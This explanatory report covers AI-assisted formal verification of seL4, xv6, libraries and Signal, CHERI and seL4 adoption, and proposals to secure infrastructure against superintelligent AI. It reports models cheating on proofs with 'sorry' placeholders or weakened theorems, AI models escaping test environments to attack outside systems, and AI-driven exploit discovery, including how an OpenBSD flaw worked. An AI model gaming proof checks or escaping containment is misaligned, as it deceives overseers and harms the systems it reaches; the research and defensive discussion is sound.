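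### What Linux would cost by hand

In an online discussion, one commenter estimated that bringing Linux to seL4's standard would cost $16 billion, based on $400 per line for 40 million lines. The commenter called this an extremely naive extrapolation, and it ignores the square law that makes LionsOS's small components cheaper to verify. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) derived this law in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* by comparing the sizes of formal statements and their proofs. They studied 15,018 lemmas, which are small theorems used to build larger proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues found that the sizes of seL4's specification and code are closely related.

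*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines these results. If a reference project with *L* lines took effort *P*, a project with *n* lines would take:

effort = *P* × (*n*/*L*)²

At $400 a line, a kernel of 10,000 lines costs $4 million. For Linux, the formula gives:

$4 million × (40,000,000 / 10,000)² = $64 trillion

This estimate is 4,000 times the commenter's guess. The guess would be right if Linux consisted of 4,000 separate pieces, each the size of seL4, and if connecting the proofs took no work. But any part of the Linux kernel can write to any other part's memory, so the pieces are not separate. Verifying only the code that one machine loads would cost much less. If that code were a tenth of the total, the formula would give $640 billion.

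Nobody has data on a project thousands of times the size of seL4, so the larger figure is not a forecast either. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) uses the same square law to argue against comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code.

The square law also limits the benefit of faster proofs. If AI made the work 100 times faster, the same effort would cover only ten times as much code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* caps the effort at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux. With that much effort, people could verify roughly 100,000 lines without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and a million with a hundredfold one. The article gave three to ten times as the most plausible speed-up for the next few years.

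### Proposing steps and checking them

A proof assistant can judge every attempt at a proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts without a person reading them. The basic loop is:

1. The proof assistant displays the goals that remain to be proved.
2. A language model proposes the next step, such as "replace this function with its definition".
3. The proof assistant runs the step and returns either an error or a new list of goals.
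4. If no goals remain, the proof is complete. Otherwise the search continues from the most promising list of goals found so far.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a lemma about swapping the capabilities in two slots. The lemma is that if all the kernel's references to objects are valid before the swap, they remain valid afterwards. The human proof first replaces the swap with its definition, which includes writing each capability to the other's slot. It then applies known lemmas about such operations until no goals remain. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025, for a complete proof, and both failed. One cited a lemma that does not exist, and the other left seven goals unproved.

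Their own system uses a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 182,000 examples, each pairing a list of goals with the step a human took next. For each list of goals, the model proposes 128 steps. If Isabelle rejects a step because it names a nonexistent lemma, a program tries the real lemmas with the most similar names. Other tools discard duplicates and look for counterexamples, which show that a goal is false and not worth pursuing. For one theorem about integer overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates and 52% of the rest led to false goals, leaving roughly 2,250.

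The system then ranks what remains. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ to the *k* steps so far, the score is essentially their average logarithm:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₖ) / *k*

Without the division, every extra step would lower the score, and the search would neglect long proofs. If the search runs out of attempts, the system passes the 16 best candidates to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that tries to finish them with automatic solvers.

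### Why a false proof fails and a false specification passes

Language models often invent things. In a sample of failed proof searches, 61% of errors came from steps that named an unavailable lemma, method or constant. These mistakes waste time but cannot produce a false theorem, because Isabelle's core rejects the faulty steps. Kleppmann therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for language models.

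A model can still cheat outside the core by leaving the placeholder "sorry" in place of a difficult step or by replacing the theorem with an easier one. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof as successful only if it contains no such placeholders. The person running the system also has to set the theorem's statement in advance and check that the finished proof proves that statement.

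A proof assistant cannot tell whether the statement is what people need. Slides from the makers of Lean (2026) describe how an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved it correct. For data no larger than a chosen limit, the main theorem is in essence:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem too. The converted library does compress files, but the evidence for that is the test suite it passed. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a damaged or malicious file.

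Errors can also occur in the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow found by running a verified version of zlib on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The faulty code was in Lean's runtime, which supports every compiled Lean program and which the proof had assumed worked.

### Results on seL4's own theorems

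seL4's proof contains tens of thousands of theorems and lemmas with known proofs, so researchers use it as a test. They hide a proof and ask an AI system to find one. An early test, Selene, used GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues call their own system AutoReal. It receives a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and writes the whole proof at once with an explanation of each step.

| System | Model | Test | Proved |
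|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340 theorems with short proofs | 27.1% |
| AutoReal (February 2026) | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 | 660 theorems from all ten parts of the proof | 51.7% |
| Sledgehammer alone | none | about 2,800 theorems | 40.3% |
| He and colleagues (July 2026) | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 | the same 2,800 | 77.6% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method with a newer model, GPT-4o, on their own test, it proved only 5.6%.

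Search and tools greatly increased the share of theorems proved. On a sample of 200 theorems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5% on its own and 12.5% with search. Retrieving similar proofs and relevant lemmas raised this to 33%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52%. The small model trained on seL4 reached 70% with search and Sledgehammer but without the retrieved examples.

Most of the theorems the system proved were easy. Their original proofs average about three lines and make up only 36.2% of all the lines in the test. The system proved around 20% of the 393 theorems whose original proofs had more than ten lines. Most failed searches went more than ten steps deep before running out of attempts, so the system often made progress but could not plan a long argument.

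The researchers also report that the system would save experts 79.8% of the effort of writing proofs. To calculate this, they gave it longer and longer opening portions of each human proof and recorded when it could finish the rest. The figure probably overstates the saving, because a one-line proof counts as much as a fifty-line one, and the human's first lines already point the system in the right direction. The system could not finish 14% of the proofs even when given 90% of each one.

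### Known theorems and new proofs

seL4's proofs are public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Zhang and colleagues excluded the test proofs from their own training data, but the model they started from may already have learned some of them. He and colleagues found little sign of memorised proofs. Before they trained their two small models on seL4, these models proved almost nothing, even with search. After training, their proofs usually differed from the human ones, and the difference grew with length. For one lemma about memory faults, the human proof is a single compound step, while the system found a proof with 29 steps.

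A milder form of overlap remains. A test theorem may closely resemble one from training, because seL4's proofs repeat many patterns and the researchers divided the theorems mostly at random. The success rate was 67.6% for theorems about system initialisation, a part of the project that was absent from the training data.

Even without any overlap, finding a hidden proof is easier than verifying new software. In the test, someone has already stated the theorem correctly, proved the lemmas it needs and fixed the code so that the theorem is true. The original team had to do all of this. During verification, NICTA found 160 errors in the C code and about 150 each in the design and the specification. Until they were fixed, the team was sometimes trying to prove false statements. In the test by He and colleagues, 23 of 241 failed theorems led to a goal with a counterexample, which the researchers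 attributed to mistakes in preparing the benchmark.

### A kernel in 102 days

New proofs about whole systems are therefore better evidence of what AI can do. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early test of the coding agent Claude Code, found that the agent completed many complex steps but needed a human "project manager". The largest result for a kernel so far divided the work in the same way. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle, for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 240 lines of proof per line of code, which is ten times seL4's ratio.

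The proof starts from the compiled kernel and the official Sail model of RISC-V. It therefore covers the start-up code, the assembly, the handling of the TLB and a disk controller with direct memory access, all of which seL4's proofs leave at least partly to assumptions. It also covers eight cores running one shared kernel, while seL4's proofs still cover only one core. One theorem about the whole machine is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Another result is that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory.

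The work revealed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the RISC-V model. But the theorems do not guarantee that the machine ever produces output, or that one program's secrets cannot leak to another. seL4's proofs still go further on the second property.

The two researchers planned the proof in detail and designed its intermediate layers. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Rocq checks the proofs, so the researchers did not have to read them.

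Verifying a kernel of this size by hand would take about 9 person-years by the square law. If both researchers worked on it full-time, they spent a little over half a person-year, which is a speed-up of about 16 times. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties, but the speed-up is already above the range of three to ten times that *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives as most plausible.

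### Libraries, protocols and processors

Many open-source libraries already have fuzz tests, which feed a program random data and watch for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that replaced such tests with proofs for 123 libraries. Nobody had to write a specification from scratch, because a fuzz test already implies a rough one: the program should not fail on any input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved this property for every input of up to 64 megabytes and found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an exploitable overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

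Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Most of the proofs show that a library does not fail, but not that its answers are right. For the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard.

These proofs concern RISC-V programs built with a small C library called musl, while most people run the same libraries on x86 or Arm with a more complicated one, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 and glibc make the task. The musl function for comparing two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, but the glibc implementation used on the test machine has 316. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof about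 an x86 Linux process from start to exit.

The theorem covers every run of one program on one model of processor. It assumes that Linux grants the program's requests for memory and that nothing else interferes with the process. It does not rule out a crash in glibc's start-up code, before the program's own code begins. This is far from a verified application, but it shows that AI-assisted proofs can handle the kind of machine code that ordinary computers run.

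For the messaging app Signal, the goal was security rather than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified key properties of Signal's main library, libsignal, without changing the code. One of these, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. A person guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. A proof counted only if Lean accepted it for the specification that people had approved. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

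AI has also produced compilers and processors with proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one researcher used consumer AI subscriptions to build an application, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor design in five weeks. No human wrote any of the circuit description or reviewed any proof. The design has been sent to a shared manufacturing run.

*High Voltage*, from Galois, describes an unfinished attempt by Galois and the company Math, Inc., with funding from RAND, to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code. The code sets up connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for private networks. Galois is using Rocq and Math, Inc. is using Lean on the same code. If they fail, they plan to publish a detailed account of what stopped them, which would be useful because successes are published much more often.

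### Specifications that people still have to review

In these projects, AI also writes many of the specifications. This is safe for the intermediate ones, such as the description of a single function inside xv6. If that description is wrong, either the function's proof fails or the description is too weak to support the final theorem. This process does not catch errors in the final theorem or in the model of the machine, so people have to review both.

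The trusted specifications and processor model can be a lot to read. In the Signal project, they come to about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. Other projects can reuse the processor model, but each new program needs its own specification.

If an AI system derives a specification from existing code, it may copy the code's mistakes. For example, it might read K's code, write the specification "K returns a valid signature for each document it receives", and then prove that the code meets it. The proof would be correct, but K would still sign the forged payment order, because the code doesn't contain the rule that a client must have requested the signature.

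*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked a model to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

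Experts get specifications wrong too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification errors in real libraries, including an encryption library at Amazon's cloud division. AI could help reviewers by translating formal statements into plain language, as Kleppmann suggests, but the translation might leave out important details.

### Concurrency, upkeep and proofs in different tools

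People long struggled to verify software that runs on several cores because they lacked good methods, not just time. The xv6 proof shows that AI agents can carry out such proofs once experts have designed a method. Its memory model lets a core read slightly outdated values but assumes that all cores see writes in the same order, so the theorems do not cover processors that reorder writes more freely. The x86 work by Zellic and V12 so far covers only single-threaded programs.

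When software changes, its proof has to be updated too. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described seL4's proof as the only one of its scale that people had maintained while the system changed over almost a decade. AI should make this less work, because repairing a proof uses the same loop of proposals and checks as writing one, but starts from the old proof. The xv6 researchers have already moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean.

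Proofs about compiled code can become outdated even if the source stays the same, since a new compiler version may produce different instructions. People would also find it hard to repair a million lines of proof that nobody has read. It is too early to know how well the large AI-written proofs of 2026 can be maintained through years of changes.

Combining proofs is even harder when they come from different tools. Suppose K's designer wanted to run the verified Signal library on seL4. The library's proof is in Lean, the kernel's is in Isabelle, and neither tool can use the other's theorems. Each proof also has its own model of an Arm processor, so an engineer would have to show that the two models agree, for instance on which registers a kernel call preserves. The library's proof would also need a precise description of what seL4's calls do, which Sison has only partly supplied. The xv6 project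 avoided these problems by using one proof assistant and one machine model for the kernel and its programs, so the theorem about `echo` could build on the theorems about the kernel.

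## Where these systems are in use and what replacing older ones takes

Verified software protects a machine only once it is installed. seL4 already runs in some products, mainly for defence, government and cars. Commercial CHERI chips are only starting to arrive, and the first are for small devices.

### seL4 in products and trials

By 2020, seL4's uses ranged from defence systems to autonomous air and ground vehicles, according to *seL4 developers create open source foundation* (2020) from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.

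Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has worked with seL4 since 2016. According to the seL4 Foundation, the NCSC first studied how the kernel's theorems fit its own process for assessing security systems. It then invested in the wider seL4 ecosystem and, over the last few years, has worked on products and systems that use the kernel. When it joined the foundation, the NCSC said that seL4 had an important role in "the next generation of high-assurance devices".

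The Chinese carmaker NIO has a product line called SkyOS, which includes a hypervisor, an operating system and the software layer above it. Lotus joined the seL4 Foundation in 2021 to use the kernel for autonomous driving. Both are entering a market where QNX, a commercial microkernel without seL4's proofs, is already in more than 275 million cars.

Many other projects are still trials. The table follows the developers' own descriptions from 2026.

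| Organisation | Use of seL4 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIO | Software for cars | Product line |
| NCSC | Security products and systems | Some in real use |
| Kry10 | Operating system for government and commercial customers | In use by partners, preparing for safety certification |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Showing a less trusted network on a secure computer's screen | Working system |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory and US Air Force Research Laboratory | Satellite software | Platform built, tools for moving old software in development |
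| ABB | Protection and control equipment for energy and transport | Evaluation |
| Trusted Science and Technology | Uncrewed US Army ground vehicles | Proof of concept |
| DornerWorks | Small reconnaissance robot that soldiers or police can throw | Demonstration |

Industrial control, where equipment stays in place longest, is therefore mostly at the evaluation stage.

### CHERI chips and the RISC-V standard

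Arm never turned Morello into a product, so companies that want CHERI hardware are mostly looking to RISC-V, where the smallest processors came first. CHERIoT 1.0, released in November 2025, is a stable specification for microcontrollers, the simple processors inside sensors, locks and motor controllers. *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* (Finney, 2025) lists two processor designs that follow it, CHERIoT-Ibex and the larger CHERIoT-Kudu, which can start two instructions at once.

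The British company SCI Semiconductor is building a commercial chip, ICENI, around CHERIoT-Ibex. *CHERIoT 1.0* (CHERIoT Platform, 2025) reported that the first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory when the specification came out, and that SCI planned mass production for 2026. The company raised £5 million in September 2026 to expand production, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept* (Today's Startup News, 2026). Two months later, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described ICENI as in development, so large-scale deliveries have probably not begun.

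According to the CHERI Research Centre, Microsoft published an article in May 2026 about its use of CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor it created. The engineering organisation lowRISC has announced that Earl Grey 2, a version of its OpenTitan security chip, will support CHERI. Such chips check that a larger machine starts with genuine software.

Larger CHERI processors are further from use. Codasip announced its 700 family in October 2023 as the first commercial version of CHERI for RISC-V, according to RISC-V International's *Codasip announces first commercial implementation of CHERI memory protection* (2023). But Codasip sells designs, which its customers still have to build into chips. Watson (2025) reports in *Recent updates on CHERI and the CHERI Research Centre (CRC)* that CheriBSD ran on three processors that follow the draft CHERI standard for RISC-V, including CVA6-CHERI and Codasip's X730.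 All three ran on reconfigurable chips, which are far slower than manufactured processors.

As of August 2026, RISC-V International had not ratified the CHERI extension. It had planned to freeze the text in June 2025 and have its technical committee approve it that August, but the architecture reviewers were still discussing how to organise the extension in October 2025. Their comments led to new binary codes for the instructions, according to RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1*. A chip that follows an earlier draft would misread programs compiled for the new one, so manufacturers have a good reason to wait.

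The August 10 draft, version 0.9.9, made only small changes to the main text, according to RISC-V International's *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026), so the design seems close to final. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* explains that a specification becomes version 1.0 only after a freeze, a 30-day public review and approval by both the technical committee and the board. Version 1.0 will leave out the hypervisor extension, which processors use to run virtual machines efficiently, so designers who want to combine CHERI on RISC-V with old software in virtual machines may have to wait for a later standard.

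### Moving existing software

To move a C program to CHERI, developers recompile it and fix the places where it treats pointers as plain numbers. Suppose K, the signing device's key store, saves a pointer in a 64-bit integer and later converts it back. The resulting pointer has no validity tag, so K stops when it tries to use that pointer. Code that assumes a pointer is 8 bytes long also fails, because a capability is 16.

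Watson reports that the amount of C and C++ adapted for CHERI grew from about 5 million lines to more than 250 million during Digital Security by Design, the British programme that produced Morello. That is too much code to rewrite by hand, so the great majority of lines must have needed no changes. The total doesn't measure how well the programs work.

Language engines such as V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, need more work than recompiling because they generate machine code as they run and manage their own memory. Support in standard development tools is also incomplete. Richardson and Clarke (2026) added the first support for the draft RISC-V extension to the main version of LLVM, a widely used compiler, on May 29. This initial support left out loads, stores and jumps, which were to be added later.

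Moving a product to seL4 is harder, because programs written for Linux expect services that the kernel does not provide. Developers therefore usually start with a virtual machine. DornerWorks is preparing tools for the satellite project that would let engineers proceed as follows:

1. They put all the old flight software into one virtual machine on seL4 and connect it to the new system.
2. They rewrite one application to run outside the virtual machine, and remove the old copy.
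3. They repeat this for every application that needs strong protection, and leave the less critical ones where they are.

The satellite has working software at every stage, so its operators can launch before the engineers have finished. As in the HACMS trials, the first step does not protect the old applications from one another.

In the Army vehicle project, the robot software can run on a cut-down Linux above seL4 or directly on seL4, and the developers have a proof of concept for each. For the direct version, they plan to keep essential functions such as remote driving and drop others, such as visualisation, to save memory and reduce delays.

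Older industrial systems such as ABB's take a long time to replace. Several teams wrote the software in ABB's equipment over decades, for different operating systems, and some functions must respond within strict time limits. A safety authority may also have to recertify a function after changes. ABB is testing a design in which seL4 isolates the certified functions, so engineers can update the rest without repeating as much of the certification.

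Some factories also depend on Windows. UNSW Sydney has extended LionsOS to run Windows as a guest on 64-bit x86 processors, but seL4 has no integrity theorem for that architecture.

### Why buyers, suppliers and regulators wait for one another

People who work on certification describe a deadlock. Suppliers won't invest in tools and training for formal verification until there is a market for it. Buyers won't demand it until an authority requires it, and authorities won't require a method that too few suppliers and engineers can deliver. An official who replaced a familiar requirement with an unfamiliar one would also bear more responsibility if the new one failed.

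CHERI has a similar problem. Watson, who directs the CHERI Research Centre, says most consumers and companies show little demand for products that resist attack. A supplier who spends money on memory safety has less to spend on the features customers ask for. Data-centre operators could also object that CHERI uses 2 to 5% more memory, but Watson is sceptical of this and thinks the remaining obstacle is incentives rather than technology.

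Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 puts more of the blame on the researchers. In a keynote at the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, he called the remaining obstacles largely self-inflicted, citing exaggerated promises, tools that are painful to use and barely work together, and a habit of staying in the laboratory. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Better tools would help a supplier who already wants to use seL4, but a supplier whose customers never ask about security would still need a reason to adopt it.

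One reason customers don't ask is that they lack a simple way to say what they want. According to Eftimakis in *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate*, the European standards body ETSI has published a draft that defines five levels of memory safety. Level 0 is ordinary development in a language like C. Level 2 requires enforcement through a safe language, formal methods or protection such as CHERI, and level 4 requires it across the whole system. A power company could then write "level 4" into a contract without choosing the technology, though no one is yet required to.

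### European law and British funding

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could create some of the missing demand. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. Manufacturers can follow a "harmonised standard", which authorities accept as evidence that a product complies.

The first drafts of the standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. A manufacturer that had proved its code free of memory errors would still have had to search for them with a weaker tool or use a memory-safe language. June Andronick of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation therefore proposed recognising proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as security measures. The standard's drafters have accepted all three, but the text is not yet final.

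For the first of these, the April draft of ETSI's *Cybersecurity (CYBER); Cyber Resilience Act (CRA); Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) requires a proof for "all security-relevant parts of the product". Read literally, this requirement means a verified kernel would not be enough for a complete operating system whose drivers and file system have no proofs. The manufacturer must also list the proof's assumptions in enough detail for someone to check them on the actual product.

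The draft can recognise a measure without requiring it. It lists the required measures separately for each of 16 kinds of product, from Bluetooth speakers to servers with many untrusted users. The act applies to products that companies sell, so it gives a factory no direct reason to replace a controller it already owns.

British policy has concentrated on the supply of CHERI technology. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, announced £21 million in November 2025 to help move CHERI from research into products. Earlier, Digital Security by Design ran competitions for new CHERI chips and software. The government also funds the CHERI Research Centre, which has around 40 contributors. This money reduces the risk for the first suppliers, but they still need customers.

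### How long replacement takes

A company that wants CHERI in new industrial equipment first needs a chip. Arm shipped the first Morello boards between two and three years after announcing the project. SCI was still expanding production of ICENI ten months after receiving the first chips. A reasonable guess is therefore that a new chip would take three years to reach first samples and another year to reach large quantities.

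Old equipment then has to wear out. Products in critical infrastructure may stay in service for 10, 15 or even 20 years, according to Wallace, in *Beyond Software Patching*. Suppose owners replace equipment only at the end of its service life, *T*, and that its ages are evenly spread. If the new chips become available after *d* years, the share of equipment replaced by year *t* is:

share = (*t* − *d*) / *T*, for *t* between *d* and *d* + *T*

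The table uses *d* = 4, except in the last column, which uses *d* = 2 in case AI shortens the chip's design by two years.

| Service life | Half replaced | All replaced | All replaced with faster chip design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9 years | 14 years | 12 years |
| 15 years | 11.5 years | 19 years | 17 years |
| 20 years | 14 years | 24 years | 22 years |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time to design and certify the equipment around the chip, and are based on every buyer choosing CHERI as soon as it is available. Watson's goal is universal adoption of strong memory safety, by any suitable method, within 30 years.

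seL4 can spread faster because it runs on many existing processors. If a controller has a suitable one, its manufacturer could in principle deliver the new kernel as a software update. The work then lies mainly in moving the old applications and drivers, and in certifying the result. Very small controllers without a memory management unit cannot run seL4. CHERIoT is designed for such devices, but they would need new chips.

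AI can shorten most of the software work. It can write proofs, find code that would fail on CHERI, rewrite old applications and describe devices for verification. Kansas State University and its partners are developing AI agents that write component code, tests and safety evidence for seL4 systems, while people approve the design and required properties. AI can also speed up chip design, as the verified processor produced in five weeks suggests.

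It has less effect on steps that happen outside a computer. A factory still has to make the chips, and engineers have to test them at their operating temperatures and voltages. A certifier has to accept the evidence, and technicians have to visit each site, often during a planned shutdown. The RISC-V public review also lasts 30 days, no matter how quickly the specification is drafted.

Service life is the largest term in the estimate, and it depends on the owners. If they replaced 20-year equipment after 10 years, the whole process would finish 10 years earlier, which is five times the time saved by faster chip design. But they would have to buy equipment twice as often.

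## Proposals to secure infrastructure before superintelligent AI arrives

Replacing older industrial equipment could take more than 20 years, and some researchers think AI systems far more capable than people could arrive well before then. Several groups therefore want to rebuild the most important software and hardware on proved foundations first. Their shared argument has five steps:

1. AI systems find flaws in existing software faster than people can fix them.
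2. Isolation that engineers had only presumed to work has already failed against AI systems.
3. A proof about a boundary covers every program an attacker could run, including programs that only a superintelligent AI could write.
4. AI makes such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.
5. Every other defence runs on compilers, kernels and processors, so these should come first.

The verification of a whole kernel in 102 days is good evidence for the fourth step. Hickey goes further and argues that verification is essential to productivity at the speed of AI, but this conclusion comes from one specialist's project.

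### Old flaws in well-tested software

The best evidence for the first step comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave copies of Claude Mythos Preview the source code of well-known programs, on machines with no internet connection, and asked each copy to look for a vulnerability in a different file. Another copy then filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial. In about a month, the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

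One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When one machine sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender's kernel keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. It decided whether position *a* came before position *b* by calculating *a* − *b* as a signed 32-bit number and testing whether the result was negative. This works only if the positions are less than 2³¹ apart. An attacker could report a start about 2³¹ away from the real data, so that one position counted as both before the gap and after the last byte received. The kernel would then delete the only gap in its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

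The bug resembles the one in `store`, which checked the upper limit of an index but not the lower one. No normal program would send such a range, so everyday use never revealed the bug. A proof that the list stays intact would have had to cover that case. The search that found the bug took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. Given a set of flaws in Firefox, it produced a working exploit 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

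When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. That figure reflects the backlog after one month, not a permanent rate, and part of the delay came from having people check each serious report before sending it on. A well-funded team can move much faster. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security flaws in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

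Galois regards that number as alarming, because an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers fix 99% of them. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each of the ten that remain, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The calculation treats the two searches as independent. If both sides use the same model, the developers will probably already have found most of the flaws the attacker finds, so the real risk would be lower. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run for this reason, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they warn that the transition may be tumultuous. A new, more capable model can also find flaws that every earlier search missed. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of random testing and human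 review had missed.

Attackers already target infrastructure. Galois describes attackers who used Claude and GPT models in an attempt to break into the water system of the Monterrey area in Mexico, which serves more than five million people.

For the second step, ARI, a US policy organisation, describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment without internet access in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), systems from Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside systems during tests. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The flaw let a malicious guest write to the host's memory. The developers had used a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in code where the language allows direct use of pointers. The model could not turn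 it into a working attack.

### Why a cleverer attacker cannot refute a theorem

The third step applies the earlier point about `store` to a superintelligent attacker: if a theorem covers every case, there is no counterexample to find. For N, the signing device's network component, and F, the frame that holds the signing key, the integrity theorem has this form, where *A* stands for its assumptions:

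if *A*, then for every program π that N could run, π does not change F

"Every program" includes programs that nobody has written yet and programs that no person could understand. Galois therefore describes proving a system correct as "the last patch you need", which is true only for the property stated in the theorem and only while *A* holds.

### What the proposals would build

In *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson describe a world with many intelligent agents, human and artificial, none of which rules the rest. They expect these agents to have very unequal abilities but argue that secure boundaries would still let the agents cooperate voluntarily.

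Suppose a small company hires an AI agent that is far better at accounting than its staff. On a secure system, the company can give the agent one capability to read the accounts and another to write a draft report, and the agent cannot touch anything else. The two sides will make a deal only if, for each party *i*:

value of the deal to *i* ≥ value of refusing to *i*

Without a boundary, the agent could take the company's money with or without a deal, so refusing would be worth little to the company, and it might have to accept bad terms. The boundary makes refusal a real option for the weaker side. The book favours capability systems such as seL4 for this purpose, but it offers a direction for research and institutions rather than a project with a budget and a deadline.

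In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the more ambitious proposal that powerful AI systems themselves come with proofs that they meet requirements set by people. They call this the only path that guarantees control. AI would write the proofs and help turn what neural networks have learned into a form that people can verify. The paper proposes challenge problems but no budget.

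Omohundro describes the aim more narrowly in replies to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay by Andrew Dickson, as protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. He says software should have no security holes, cryptography should resist mathematical attack, hardware should not leak signals and social institutions should withstand manipulation. With provable hardware, people could also limit how much computing power an AI system gets and control whether it can copy itself.

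Omohundro also answers an objection from computer science. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and similar results rule out a general method for verifying software. But engineers only need to verify the programs they use, and they can design those so that a proof is feasible, as seL4's developers did.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark now recommends using a powerful neural network to write a program with a proof, then running the program instead of the network, so that nobody has to prove anything about the network. This approach suits tasks that an ordinary program can do, such as encrypting messages. Tegmark conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge this way as networks become more intelligent, but nobody has established this.

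In *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, the nonprofit Atlas Computing proposes AI tools that turn plain language into specifications, help people compare specifications and find unusual cases, write programs that meet the specifications, and prove that they do. The organisation also supports research, helps researchers found companies and educates policymakers. It thinks AI could spread formal verification "in years not decades", but gives no budget or dates. It also overstates the results of the HACMS trials by saying the attackers had physical access, which the trials excluded.

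### The British programme and its change of plan

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains two changes. AI improved faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models into tools that any model can use. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely in the time available, so the programme shifted from controlling how AI acts towards making society more resilient and protecting the systems that AI could attack.

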